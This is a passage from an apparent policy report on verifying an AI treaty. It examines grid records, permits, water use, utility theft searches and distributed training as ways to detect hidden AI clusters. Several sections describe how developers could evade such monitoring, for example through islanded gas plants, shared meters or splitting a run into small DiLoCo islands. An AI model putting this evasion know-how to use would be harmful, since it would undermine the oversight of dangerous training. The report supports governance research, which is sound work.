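Images also don't show how much of the capacity is in use, or whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance typically keep a data center's average power draw at 60 to 80 percent of its capacity. At Abilene, the difference between 60 and 80 percent of IT power is about 165 megawatts, more than the servers of a 100,000-H100 cluster draw at full load.

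## Grid connections, permits and water records

The developer of a large data center usually asks a utility for power before anyone clears the land, then applies for generator permits and water. These documents can include details that satellite images don't show, such as the owner's name and how many megawatts the site will eventually draw. But whoever holds the documents decides whether to release them, so they are harder for a foreign government to use than satellite images.

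### The paper trail of a large site

The first document is normally the interconnection request, in which the developer states where the site will be, how much power it will need and when. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then simulate the grid with the new load added. They check whether lines or transformers would overload, for example after another line fails, and list the upgrades the site would require. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed in November 2026 to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

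The table shows the usual pattern in the United States. Practice varies by state and utility.

| Record | Who holds it | When it appears | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | utility or grid operator | often years before opening | usually only as regional totals |
| Grid study | utility or grid operator | after the request | rarely in full |
| Substation and transformer order | manufacturer and buyer | a year or more before power flows | no, but local land-use approvals often are |
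| Air permit for generators | state or local environmental agency | normally before installation | yes |
| Water contract | city or water district | before opening | sometimes, and often disputed |

The air permit is the most useful of these to an outsider, because it is public and normally lists the generators with their ratings. Backup generators have to supply the whole site in a blackout, so their combined rating gives a rough idea of facility power. A permit for 60 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, ten of them spares, would suggest a site of about 150 megawatts. The estimate would be too low if the operator bought fewer generators because it was willing to let training jobs stop during a blackout.

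Developers sometimes install generators before they have a permit. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis site in spring 2025, when the company had no air permit for them. It had applied to run 15, and the county health department granted that permit in July. In September 2026, three environmental groups sued the developers of two data center campuses in San Antonio over gas plants that the groups say are illegal (Environmental Integrity's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio*, 2026). An analyst can compare images with permit records to spot equipment that has no permit, which is a good reason to ask questions. Permits may become less informative, however. According to Earthjustice's *AI data centers are trying to avoid accountability*, a campaign page by an environmental law group, a proposed federal rule would let backup generators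 avoid clean air rules. Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026) counts at least 30 federal actions since January 2025 that weaken pollution safeguards or shift costs onto the public, and some of them reduce public input on new projects.

Interconnection requests appear early, but they greatly overstate what developers will build, because developers often request power in several places and then build in one. Texas had an estimated 474 gigawatts of requests in August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the state's record peak demand and about 23 times the combined facility power of all the sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database. When the state decided to audit the queue, the list shrank to 250 to 300 projects with 200 gigawatts of demand (ABC13 Houston, 2026,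 *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). These projects average about 700 megawatts each, and there are few enough that inspectors could visit them all.

A hidden site would more likely be missing from the connection queue, since a converted factory may not need a new connection. The utility's metering data would still show a change in how the customer uses power, but the connection file would not.

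### What water use reveals

A 100-megawatt site cooled only by evaporation loses about 3,600 cubic meters of water a day, or one cubic meter for every 0.67 megawatt-hours of heat. It has to take in more than that because evaporation leaves minerals behind, and operators drain part of the water before the minerals clog the equipment. If they let the minerals reach four times their original concentration, the site takes in 4,800 cubic meters a day and drains 1,200. An inspector with meters on the intake and drain pipes could subtract the outflow from the intake to find how much water evaporated, and estimate the heat from that.

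One of the best-known measurements comes from The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where Google has several data center buildings. After a reporter for *The Oregonian* asked for Google's water use, the city went to court to keep it secret, but dropped the case in December 2022. According to the records, Google used 355.1 million gallons in 2021, or about 3,700 cubic meters a day, which was more than a quarter of the city's water. If between three quarters and all of it evaporated, the evaporation removed an average of 77 to 103 megawatts of heat. This estimate excludes any heat released by warming the air without evaporating water.

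Many new sites would leave no such trace. Stargate Abilene's air-cooled chillers evaporate almost nothing, and Microsoft said in 2024 that its new designs would use no water for cooling. Operators often call these systems "closed-loop", which can mislead because the loop that runs past the chips is closed in nearly every liquid-cooled data center, including those whose outdoor equipment evaporates water. The share of new sites that evaporate little is unclear because many operators publish no figures for individual sites. Regulators also have trouble getting these figures. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott complained that some data centers had failed to comply with a state survey of their water and power use, according to Burney (2026), in *Abbott Orders Comprehensive Data Center Audit Amid Surge in Texas Grid Requests*.

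Even where a site evaporates water, its water use also stands out less than its power use. An average American family uses about 1.1 cubic meters of water a day at home. The 100-megawatt site draws as much power as 75,000 homes but evaporates only as much water as about 3,200 families use. The 16-chip cluster at the limit in MIRI's draft agreement draws as much power as 20 homes. It would evaporate less than one cubic meter a day, which is less than one family uses, so a water company would have no reason to notice it.

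Water records therefore add almost nothing to power data in a search for hidden sites. Anyone hiding a site could choose dry cooling, which would raise the electricity bill, and a site with large cooling towers is already easy to recognize from above. Water records are more useful for checking the reported power use of a declared site that uses evaporative cooling. A different organization usually runs the water meter, so an operator who falsified the electricity readings would have to falsify the water readings too. This check could help most at sites that generate their own power, where no utility measures the electricity. Estimates of power from water use would still be rough because the share of heat that leaves by evaporation changes with the weather, and a monthly water bill could not reveal a training run of a few hours.

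### Existing rules on disclosure and connection

The European Union has the broadest disclosure rule. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report their energy use, water use and waste heat to an EU-wide database each year. At 1,275 watts per chip, 500 kilowatts is enough to run about 390 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about a month to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. The EU rule therefore covers sites far smaller than any that satellites can reliably identify.

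But the database has large gaps as evidence for a treaty. Operators report how efficiently they run their buildings but do not have to describe what the computers do. The EU publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. It also exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, and a government might well put a secret AI project in that category. An annual energy figure also cannot rule out a short run. A treaty could build on the existing reporting system, but it would need to change who may read the entries and which data centers are exempt.

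Ireland and Singapore set conditions that data centers must meet before they open. Ireland's energy regulator requires new data centers to provide new renewable and dispatchable generation (dispatchable plants can run on demand). Singapore's government decides which companies may add data center capacity. In its current round it has offered at least 200 megawatts, with more possible for projects that use new kinds of green energy. Both governments have made companies meet a public goal in return for scarce power, though neither policy concerns AI risk.

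Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's public utility, has rules that depend on what the customer computes. Its separate category for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains" covers businesses that devote at least 50 kilowatts of installed capacity to mining or maintaining a cryptocurrency. Fifty kilowatts would power servers containing about 39 H100s. Applicants must state this use when they request a connection, and the utility can refuse a request that is incomplete or incorrect. If a customer names another use and Hydro-Québec discovers blockchain computing within five years of switching on the power, the customer faces different connection costs.

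Customers in this category must also accept curtailment, a contracted cut in their power draw. Hydro-Québec can require miners, on two hours' notice, to drop to 5 percent of their recent peak for up to 300 hours a year. These terms suit cold evenings when heating demand is high, but they would work badly in an AI emergency, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete most of a banned run during the notice period, and 300 hours is only twelve and a half days. Still, Hydro-Québec has shown that a utility can write the purpose of a computation into a supply contract, at a scale close to the lowest limits in the treaty proposals. However, miners are easier to separate from other customers than AI training is from inference, because mining usually runs on machines that do nothing else.

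Texas offers the closest recent test of what happens when a government threatens to withhold grid connections. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to disclose duplicate requests and backup generators. A site just under that threshold could hold more than 40,000 H100s, enough to complete a banned run in about seven hours. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that on August 3, 2026, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the state's interconnection queue, and that approvals stopped pending its completion. According to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026), the state could deny grid access to projects that did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community.

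The threat worked quickly, at least on paper. Within a week, several operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to the governor's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). None of the four items concerned AI safety, but ownership is one of the facts that treaty inspectors would most want and that images cannot supply. In September, Texas regulators adopted final connection rules that were milder than their March proposal, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

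### Making access depend on safety disclosures

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk want to use the same checkpoint for AI safety. Under their proposal, the developer of a very large data center would have to disclose the site's owner and main customers along with its power demand. The developer would also have to say whether the site would train or run the most advanced models, whether foreign organizations could use the chips, how someone could shut the site down, and whether backup generators would keep it running if grid power were cut.

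An AI safety or cybersecurity authority would assess each site, with auditors to check the claims, and the grid operator would rely on its decision. Utilities already rely on electrical and fire inspectors in this way, often waiting for their approval before switching on permanent service to a new building. Sites that passed could be connected sooner, expand later, or get a supply that the utility promised not to interrupt. After opening, they would report major changes, such as new chips, a new large customer or more backup generation, and renew their approval from time to time.

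The proposal's main advantage is timing. A developer seeks a grid connection years before the chips arrive, so the authority could ask questions while refusal would still do little harm and no hospital or bank depends on the site. Power is also scarce enough that the decision would matter to the developer. The proposal would also produce a list of large sites and their customers that the authorities could consult in a crisis.

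It is unclear who in the United States could impose such a condition. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate grid, while states regulate most sales to customers. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a plan by the grid operator PJM to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM's condition concerned the reliability of the grid, which is a grid operator's business. A condition about AI models would be further from that business, so it would probably need a new law. FERC still intends to address large customers, though. In June it told grid operators to fix its concerns about them, and one commissioner said that FERC would otherwise dictate the solutions (Howland,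 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

Lobbying could also leave the rules with little effect by adding high thresholds, vague categories of use or exemptions for favored companies. The softened Texas rules show how easily this can happen, even with a simple fee. A government that collects the customer lists of every large data center could also abuse them to spy on political opponents or favor domestic firms. Supporters propose confidential reporting, time limits and outside review. These safeguards would reduce the danger, but they depend on the same government to respect them.

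A condition on new connections also does little about sites already running, unless they ask to expand. A developer who dislikes the condition can build abroad, divide the project into smaller sites or describe the work as ordinary cloud computing, though for companies under domestic law this at least takes money and time. The proposal has a more basic weakness in a treaty between rival states, because a government that runs a secret AI project also controls the office that approves its connection. The records would help foreign inspectors only if the treaty gave them access to the files and some way to compare them with the actual grid.

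### Sites that generate their own power

Developers can also avoid the checkpoint by building a power plant next to the data center. They mostly do this for speed. Waits for a grid connection in Texas can last years, according to Floodlight's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas*. Governments have encouraged this because they want to protect households from higher bills. *The rush to power data centers is weakening the Clean Air Act* (Jones, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's governor announced a moratorium on AI data centers that do not bring and pay for their own power. Stricter conditions on grid connections make private plants more attractive to developers.

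Earthjustice's *The AI Gas Rush* (2026), written with the Better Data Center Project, identifies 177 gigawatts of gas capacity that developers plan to build for US data centers. That equals 23 percent of the country's peak demand in 2025. Nine of the projects are for 4.5 gigawatts or more. Gas would supply about 80 percent of the electricity from all power projects dedicated to data centers that are due in the next five years.

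Other counts differ, partly because they cover different dates and kinds of project. Global Energy Monitor's tracker had 189 gigawatts in August, according to Martos in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. In November the research firm BloombergNEF put the US total at 165 gigawatts and warned that this was not a forecast of construction, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*. Capacity under construction is a more useful measure, and Martos puts it at 16.9 gigawatts, or 9 percent of the 189. Even that is nearly as much as the 20.4 gigawatts of facility power in Epoch AI's database. The totals also include sites that will draw some power from the grid, where the utility keeps a connection file and a meter.

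A site with no grid connection, which engineers call islanded, files no interconnection request and has no utility meter, and the grid operator cannot curtail it. It is also missing from some federal records. The Acid Rain Program, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), requires power plants to monitor their emissions continuously and report hourly data, which for most plants include electrical output. The agency publishes these data. According to EPA (2026), the program does not apply to islanded plants, because they neither sell electricity nor have to report to the Department of Energy. This is a serious loss for verifiers, who could have used the hourly data to track the power use of a data center supplied by such a plant.

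Fuel supplies are harder to keep out of records. A simple gas turbine turns about 35 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so supplying 100 megawatts burns around 650,000 cubic meters of gas a day. Delivering that much normally takes a pipeline, because tanker trucks carrying liquefied gas would have to make nearly 30 deliveries a day. The pipeline company measures what it delivers, and companies that run interstate pipelines in the United States have to post the daily volumes scheduled at their delivery points. Companies whose pipelines stay within one state, as many in Texas do, generally do not have to post them.

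To estimate electricity output from gas use, an analyst also needs to know what equipment a plant has. The best combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to drive a second generator, reach about 60 percent efficiency, so the same gas supply could produce 100 megawatts or 170, depending on the equipment. The air permit usually provides this information. Islanded plants still need construction permits, which commonly list the type and number of machines. However, developers try to avoid the strictest permitting procedures. Better Data Center Project's *Where is "Bring Your Own Power" being built?* (2026) maps four gas projects less than five miles outside the boundary of the Dallas-Fort Worth area in which ozone pollution triggers tougher permitting.

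Gas turbine manufacturers' order books are another useful record. Three companies lead the market for large turbines, and a verifier could ask them for their order books, much as it would ask the few chip factories for theirs. But Martos reports that customers of these three companies now wait several years, which has pushed developers toward piston engines and smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, found some developers using mobile generators on trucks. Order books become harder to check as the number of suppliers grows.

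Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that tracks more than 100 of these plants using air permits, securities filings, county site plans and satellite images. Its experience is fairly encouraging for verifiers. Cleanview found Novva's plant in West Jordan, Utah, one of the largest that now power a US data center directly, even though it started with almost no press attention. An image from August 2026 shows four finished blocks of gas engines there. Cleanview was also the first to report that Amazon was behind a planned 7.65-gigawatt plant in West Texas. These developers had reasons to be discreet, but they still filed their papers in the US, where reporters can read them.

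Public records give a less complete picture of a single user's power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) tried to trace the power of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had contracted 15 gigawatts of computing by October 2026. It tied between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts (39 to 64 percent) to specific sites. About 2.5 gigawatts of that is on-site gas. Some of the remainder may not have a site yet, so it can't be treated as the amount concealed. An inspector who relied on public records would have to ask the company about it.

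Small clusters leave far fewer records, whether they use the grid or generate their own power. A home backup generator can supply 26 kilowatts, enough for the 16-chip cluster. Running on one would keep the cluster's consumption off the electric meter but make it more conspicuous on the gas meter. Small generators waste about three quarters of their fuel, so the cluster would burn roughly as much gas as 50 American homes, whereas on the grid it would use as much electricity as 20.

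## How utilities have found hidden loads

Utilities have spent decades searching for hidden loads about the size of the 26-kilowatt, 16-chip cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered. Indoor cannabis farms run strong lamps for 12 to 18 hours a day. Cryptocurrency mines are even more like AI clusters, because their computers run day and night. Growers and miners often have reasons to hide, so past searches for them give some idea of what grid data can reveal.

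### Stolen power in British Columbia

In 2006, British Columbia's public utility, BC Hydro, estimated that cannabis farms were stealing 500 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. A later analysis raised the figure to 850 gigawatt-hours, an average of 97 megawatts, which cost about C$105 million a year. In a letter defending these estimates, BC Hydro wrote that theft had risen sharply after a new law let local governments obtain lists of homes with high electricity use. According to Parshall, the law flagged any home that averaged about 3.9 kilowatts or more. Growers who bypassed the meter stayed off the list, so the law probably drove some of them to steal.

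Using police files on seized farms, Parshall estimates that each site drew about 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to a 16-chip cluster, and that there were around 4,000 sites at the peak. Under a US model that includes fans and cooling, the estimate falls to perhaps 1,200 to 1,700 larger sites. BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year from 2006 to 2010, so if there were 4,000 sites, it caught roughly a tenth of them each year.

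From 2011, BC Hydro replaced its customers' meters with smart meters, which record hourly use and report it by radio. It later added energy balances. Engineers measure the power entering part of the grid, then subtract the customers' meter readings and the power that wires and transformers lose as heat. If any power is left over, someone is probably using it without paying. The table gives an invented example in which a grower steals 26 kilowatts, with one balance for a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighborhood, and another for a small transformer on that line.

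| | Whole feeder | One transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Power supplied | 4,000 kW | 60 kW |
| Total on customers' meters | 3,854 kW | 33 kW |
| Expected losses | 120 kW | 1 kW |
| Unexplained | 26 kW | 26 kW |

The missing power is almost as large as the customers' metered use at the transformer, but on the feeder it could easily be an error in the estimated losses. If the actual losses are between 2.5 and 3.5 percent of the supply, the unexplained power could be from 6 to 46 kilowatts. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by looking for a sudden jump, because the error in the estimated losses stays about the same before and after the jump. Parshall tested this on data from the Caltech campus grid and found that a 26-kilowatt jump would be five to seven times the usual noise. He found no published measurement of the smallest theft that a utility can detect on an ordinary feeder.

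An energy balance cannot find a hidden load if the customer pays for the electricity. If the grower in the example paid for the 26 kilowatts, the customers' total would rise by the same amount and no power would be missing.

BC Hydro had planned to install 30,000 devices for this purpose but settled for 9,116 measuring points, mostly on equipment it already had. With about one point for every 210 customer meters, an alarm could identify an area but not a specific address. Ground crews then searched the area for the bypass, according to the Invermere Valley Echo's *BC Hydro downgrades smart meter savings*.

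BC Hydro's *Smart meter fact sheet* reports that theft was on course to fall from 850 gigawatt-hours to 175 or less, a cut of about 80 percent. The feeder comparison explains little of this drop, because theft had been declining since 2012 and BC Hydro only began connecting the grid devices to its theft search in late 2014. Most of the early decline came from the smart meters and from analysis of meter and transformer data.

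The figures also come from a utility that had to justify a $930 million program. Media Awareness Project's *Pot Growers Cost BC Hydro $154 Million Annually, Study* reports that Jim Quail of the B.C. Public Interest Advocacy Centre objected to a study that attributed 11 percent of the province's residential electricity to cannabis farms, compared with 8 percent in Northern California. He accused the utility and the government of looking for reasons to buy the meters.

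Even if the 80 percent figure is right, it measures theft, not cannabis growing. In 2011, BC Hydro's inspectors found that 62 percent of the farms the utility had identified were stealing power, and the new devices left those growers little choice but to pay, according to Canada Breaking News' *New B.C. Hydro devices save millions of dollars from cannabis-growing power thieves* (2016). Some farms may have kept growing and started paying their bills. In 2003, BC Hydro said that privacy law stopped it from reporting paying growers to the police, according to Electricity Forum's *BC Hydro shows zero tolerance for pot growers*.

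### Sacramento's search for heavy users

At the request of police, the municipal utility in Sacramento, California (SMUD) searched the meter data of all 650,000 customers several times a year for high monthly use and suspicious hourly patterns. Such searches can expose growers who pay for their electricity. According to court filings cited by Parshall, the threshold for a referral fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The lower figure is an average of 3.8 kilowatts, about three times what a typical US household draws. A 16-chip cluster would draw almost seven times the 2023 threshold.

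The searches found growers. In 2013, SMUD reported a home with unusually high use, and the investigation led to seven houses with 2,912 cannabis plants. But according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025), SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could also explain high use. Police targeted one man whose high use came from medical equipment, according to Ban the Cams' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025). SMUD sent the police more than 33,000 tips in all, but nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate without a count of how many led to a cannabis farm.

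EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* alleges that the people who handled the lists added their own bias, with a SMUD analyst avoiding searches of homes in a mostly white neighborhood and a police official removing non-Asian names from a list before passing it on. Sacramento imposed nearly $100 million in fines on property owners in two years, more than 85 percent of them on owners of Asian descent. About 18 percent of the city's residents are Asian, according to Reason.

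In late 2025, a county judge ordered an end to the program. It violated a state law on the privacy of residents' electricity data, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose lawyers helped bring the case. SMUD had argued that the law required it to give police the data. The law has an exception for ongoing investigations, but the judge held that regular requests for data on whole zip codes, with no evidence of a crime, did not qualify. The judge dismissed a separate claim under the search and seizure clause of the state constitution.

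A treaty search for undeclared AI sites would have the same legal problem, because it would have to examine customers nobody suspects. But inspectors could skip homes, since even a 16-chip cluster would stand out in one. Parshall notes that US law protects businesses less than homes from searches, and that inspectors can sometimes get administrative warrants to search businesses. A government would probably still need a law authorizing the search and limiting who could see the results.

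### Miners in Chelan County, Malaysia and Russia

The case of Chelan County, Washington, is a closer parallel to AI because most of the unauthorized miners there paid for their power but ran large computing loads without the utility's approval. In March 2018 the county's public utility district stopped accepting applications from miners. By then it had found 28 unauthorized operations and shut down 19. The district watched for large, sustained increases in electricity use, much as utilities had done to find cannabis farms, according to Northwest News Network's *Central Washington Utility in Pursuit of Rogue Bitcoin Miners* (2018).

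KPQ, a local radio station, reported later cases, including one in a set of mini-storage units. Its article *Unauthorized Cryptocurrency Miners Face Increased Fees, Charges* gives a rate of two to three discoveries a day but mentions only three shutoffs in the previous week. A newspaper's figure of about three discoveries a week seems more likely.

The district could not see what the machines were computing, and in *A Resolution Ratifying and Confirming the Adoption of a Moratorium* (2018), its commissioners called definite confirmation "unnecessary and impractical". They told staff to judge from the hardware, changes in electrical equipment or power use, and other evidence such as advertisements. That standard may be enough for disconnecting a customer who can appeal. Under a treaty, similar evidence could justify an inspection, but it could not prove that someone had trained a banned model.

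Malaysia's national utility, TNB, has searched on a much larger scale. Its smart meters, which numbered 5.56 million by 2025, helped it detect 5,133 cases of electricity theft from 2021 to 2025, according to Bernama's *DTM And Smart Meters Help Uncover More Electricity Theft* (2026). The yearly count rose from 379 to 1,900. The energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, credited better technology, but more theft would also raise the count.

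The 5,133 cases cover theft of every kind and cost TNB 41 million ringgit, or about 8,000 ringgit each. Mining has cost it 5.14 billion ringgit since 2020, according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025). Parshall reports that TNB uncovered 14,489 premises in that period, which would make the average loss about 355,000 ringgit. However, The Sun's *TNB suffers RM5.14 billion in losses from power theft* describes these premises only as "inspected", so there may have been no theft at some of them. The gap between the two averages suggests that TNB found most of the costly mines in other ways. It also uses drones, handheld thermal cameras and meters on transformers.

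A correct alarm can still lead to the wrong person, because the account holder may not be the one using the electricity. Some Malaysian landlords rented out buildings without transferring the electricity account to the tenant, and were left owing up to hundreds of thousands of ringgit after the tenant mined cryptocurrency. The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) reports the minister's advice that owners put the account in the tenant's name.

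Russian utilities look for a change in a customer's consumption or daily load pattern. According to a deputy energy minister whom Parshall cites, a resident who uses more than 30 to 40 percent of an apartment building's electricity can expect a visit from an inspector. This test compares customers with their neighbors, so it needs no national threshold. In the Irkutsk region, where household power is cheap, the electricity retailer found more than 1,000 unregistered cryptocurrency miners in 2021. By 2025 it suspected more than 8,000 and thought the real number was significantly higher.

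In a more direct test, engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, cut off the internet in two villages without warning. The load on the grid fell by 3.2 megawatts, about as much as 900 cryptocurrency mining machines draw. Mining machines need a constant connection to receive new work, but a cluster in a distributed AI training run only exchanges updates from time to time and can compute in between, so a short interruption might not change its power draw.

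Some hidden loads were found through complaints or by chance. After residents of an apartment building in Makhachkala, Dagestan's capital, complained of unstable voltage, police and engineers found 620 mining machines in the underground garage. A routine power line inspection in another region turned up a truck with 95 machines inside.

### How much mining survived in China

These cases cover only the hidden loads that searchers found. Bitcoin mining in China is a rare case where researchers can also estimate what the searchers missed, because most miners join pools and pool operators can see roughly where their members connect from. A pool combines its members' computing and shares the earnings among them. Researchers measure mining in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle.

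China banned cryptocurrency mining in June 2021 and used its control of the grid to enforce the ban. In Sichuan province, officials gave local governments two days to shut down 26 projects that the state-owned utility, State Grid, had identified. In September the national planning agency ordered officials to analyze abnormal electricity use and inspect large data centers. State Grid also checks energy balances at individual transformers and treats monthly losses above 7 percent as a problem, according to a company patent that Parshall cites. If normal losses were 3 percent, a 26-kilowatt theft would push losses above that limit only at a transformer that supplied less than about 650 kilowatts on average.

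Many Bitcoin miners in China probably kept running after the ban and routed their internet traffic through other countries until they felt safer. The University of Cambridge's data put China's share of world mining near zero in July and August 2021, then at 22 percent, or 30 EH/s, in September. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) explains that nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. China's September figure equaled more than half of the 57 EH/s that the whole world had at its low in late June. By January 2022 China had about 40 EH/s, 21 percent of a larger world total.

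The ban drove many miners abroad, although China's share of bitcoin mining had already been falling before the crackdown, as Rauchs (2021) reported in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*. According to the Cambridge data team, the miners who stayed spread out over many small sites or used off-grid electricity.

Mining in China has continued ever since. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates that China had 115 EH/s in the third quarter of 2026, or 12.2 percent of the world total. Even with very efficient machines, mining at that rate would take about a gigawatt, enough to power servers containing nearly 800,000 H100s.

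The survival of bitcoin mining in China is evidence about the government's will to enforce its ban as well as its ability to detect violations, so it does not show that the government cannot find a gigawatt of mines. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes some of the mining as semi-tolerated. Some local governments had overbuilt data centers and had power to spare, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). The report also found that Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30 percent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 3 percent in 2022. Hardware sales figures like these can reveal a hidden industry without any grid data.

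Outsiders' estimates can be far off over short periods. In December 2025, Blockspace's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* reported that about 100 EH/s was going offline. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) cut the estimate to about 20 EH/s after finding that the steepest drops were at pools serving North America. According to Blockspace, the authorities began investigating because miners were advertising their sites on social media.

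### Why an AI cluster could be harder to find

The utilities mostly searched because they were losing money. Electricity is a large part of a miner's costs, so stealing it or getting a cheap household rate can determine whether mining is profitable. The cost of electricity matters much less to the owner of an AI cluster. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 16-chip cluster would use about $23,000 of electricity a year, while its two servers would cost roughly $500,000. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would have good reason to pay the commercial rate. The utility would then lose nothing, and Parshall expects it would find the cluster only if a regulator asked it to look. If the cluster shared a meter with a factory, neither an energy balance nor a simple search for heavy users would identify it.

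Grid data is only one source of leads. In Britain in 2013, data analysis produced 8 percent of the leads on electricity theft at five suppliers. Meter readers and similar staff produced 26 percent, and tip-offs, police and other sources produced 24 percent. A treaty inspectorate that relied on remote data alone would miss the leads that come from people.

Inspections often find nothing, even when utilities choose which sites to inspect. The Spanish company Endesa carried out about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found 71,000 cases of fraud, a rate of 17 percent. CenterPoint, a utility in Texas, confirms theft on 50 to 60 percent of its field visits. These rates come from places where theft is fairly common. Illegal AI clusters would presumably be much rarer, so the same methods would produce a larger share of false alarms.

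Searches can also be slow. Finding a cryptocurrency mine in Dagestan usually takes several weeks to several months. That is fast enough to interrupt a banned training run that would take two years on 16 H100s, but a cluster of 1,000 could finish the same run in 12 days.

All of these utilities could read their own meters and send crews to the site. A foreign inspector would have to get meter data, like connection files, from the government under suspicion. Governments do exempt themselves from their own bans. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated mining capacity rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. Someone who wrote a report on the country told Philpot that the state runs most of the mines, using power at the generation end that the national grid cannot otherwise use, while cracking down on private miners who draw from the residential grid.

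## How many hidden sites a search of the grid would find

A developer could try to hide a large training run by dividing it among many small clusters, or islands. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such runs and concluded that thermal and electrical monitoring could not detect islands below a regulator's reporting limit. Parshall later modified the simulator to estimate how many buildings inspectors would have to visit. In his model, power data rule out most buildings in the United States, and a few thousand random visits a year to the rest would probably catch a large run. That result depends mainly on the size of the run and on who controls the meters.

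### How separate sites train one model

In ordinary training, every chip works from the same version of the model. The chips process a batch of data, combine their corrections to the parameters and apply them before starting the next batch. They exchange so much data that their servers need links of hundreds of gigabits per second, so developers put the servers in one place.

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) needs far less traffic. Each island keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for a set number of steps. It then sends out only the change in its parameters since the last exchange. The islands average these changes, use the average to update the shared model and start again. Exchanging once every 30 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 30, and compression cuts it further.

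The method works in practice, though so far on a modest scale. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Participants took 30 training steps between exchanges and compressed each update more than 146-fold, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than exchanging full updates at every step would have required. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's conventionally trained Llama 2 70B, but did slightly worse than Llama on several other tests. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training. Each participant had at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which count as about 18 H100s, slightly more than the draft would allow without registration.

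*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters at 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster, so the same work needs about 1.6 times as much computing capacity. Each contributor held only a slice of the model. This matters for treaties because a limit on memory hinders DiLoCo only as long as every island has to hold a full copy. *FoMoE* (2026) describes another attempt to avoid full copies.

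Shutting down one island would not necessarily stop the run either. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes islands that never wait for one another. A central program merges the updates from whichever islands report, as long as a minimum number do. In a simulation of frequent hardware failures among 2.4 million chips, 16 independent groups spent 86 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for a single synchronized group. An inspector who found one island would remove its share of the computation, but would need records or witnesses from the site to find the others.

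### What Rahman's simulations found

Rahman gave the evader difficult conditions: at most 16 H100-equivalents per island, links of 100 megabits per second and 740 days to finish. The time limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting. If a run takes too long, a later one with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget will overtake it. The limit in years is therefore 1 divided by the sum of the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware, methods and spending. At recent rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow growth to 6 percent a year for hardware, 50 percent for methods and 3 percent for spending, which gives about two years.

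The simulator then subtracts several losses from the islands' raw computation. It subtracts 2 to 10 percent because the islands' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and about 1 percent for compression. Averaging the work of many islands loses 10 to 85 percent, because each copy has moved toward a different solution. An island's memory limits the size of the model, and a model that is too small for its amount of training also wastes computation.

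| Computation after distribution losses | Islands | Hardware cost | Well-planned run in one data center that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
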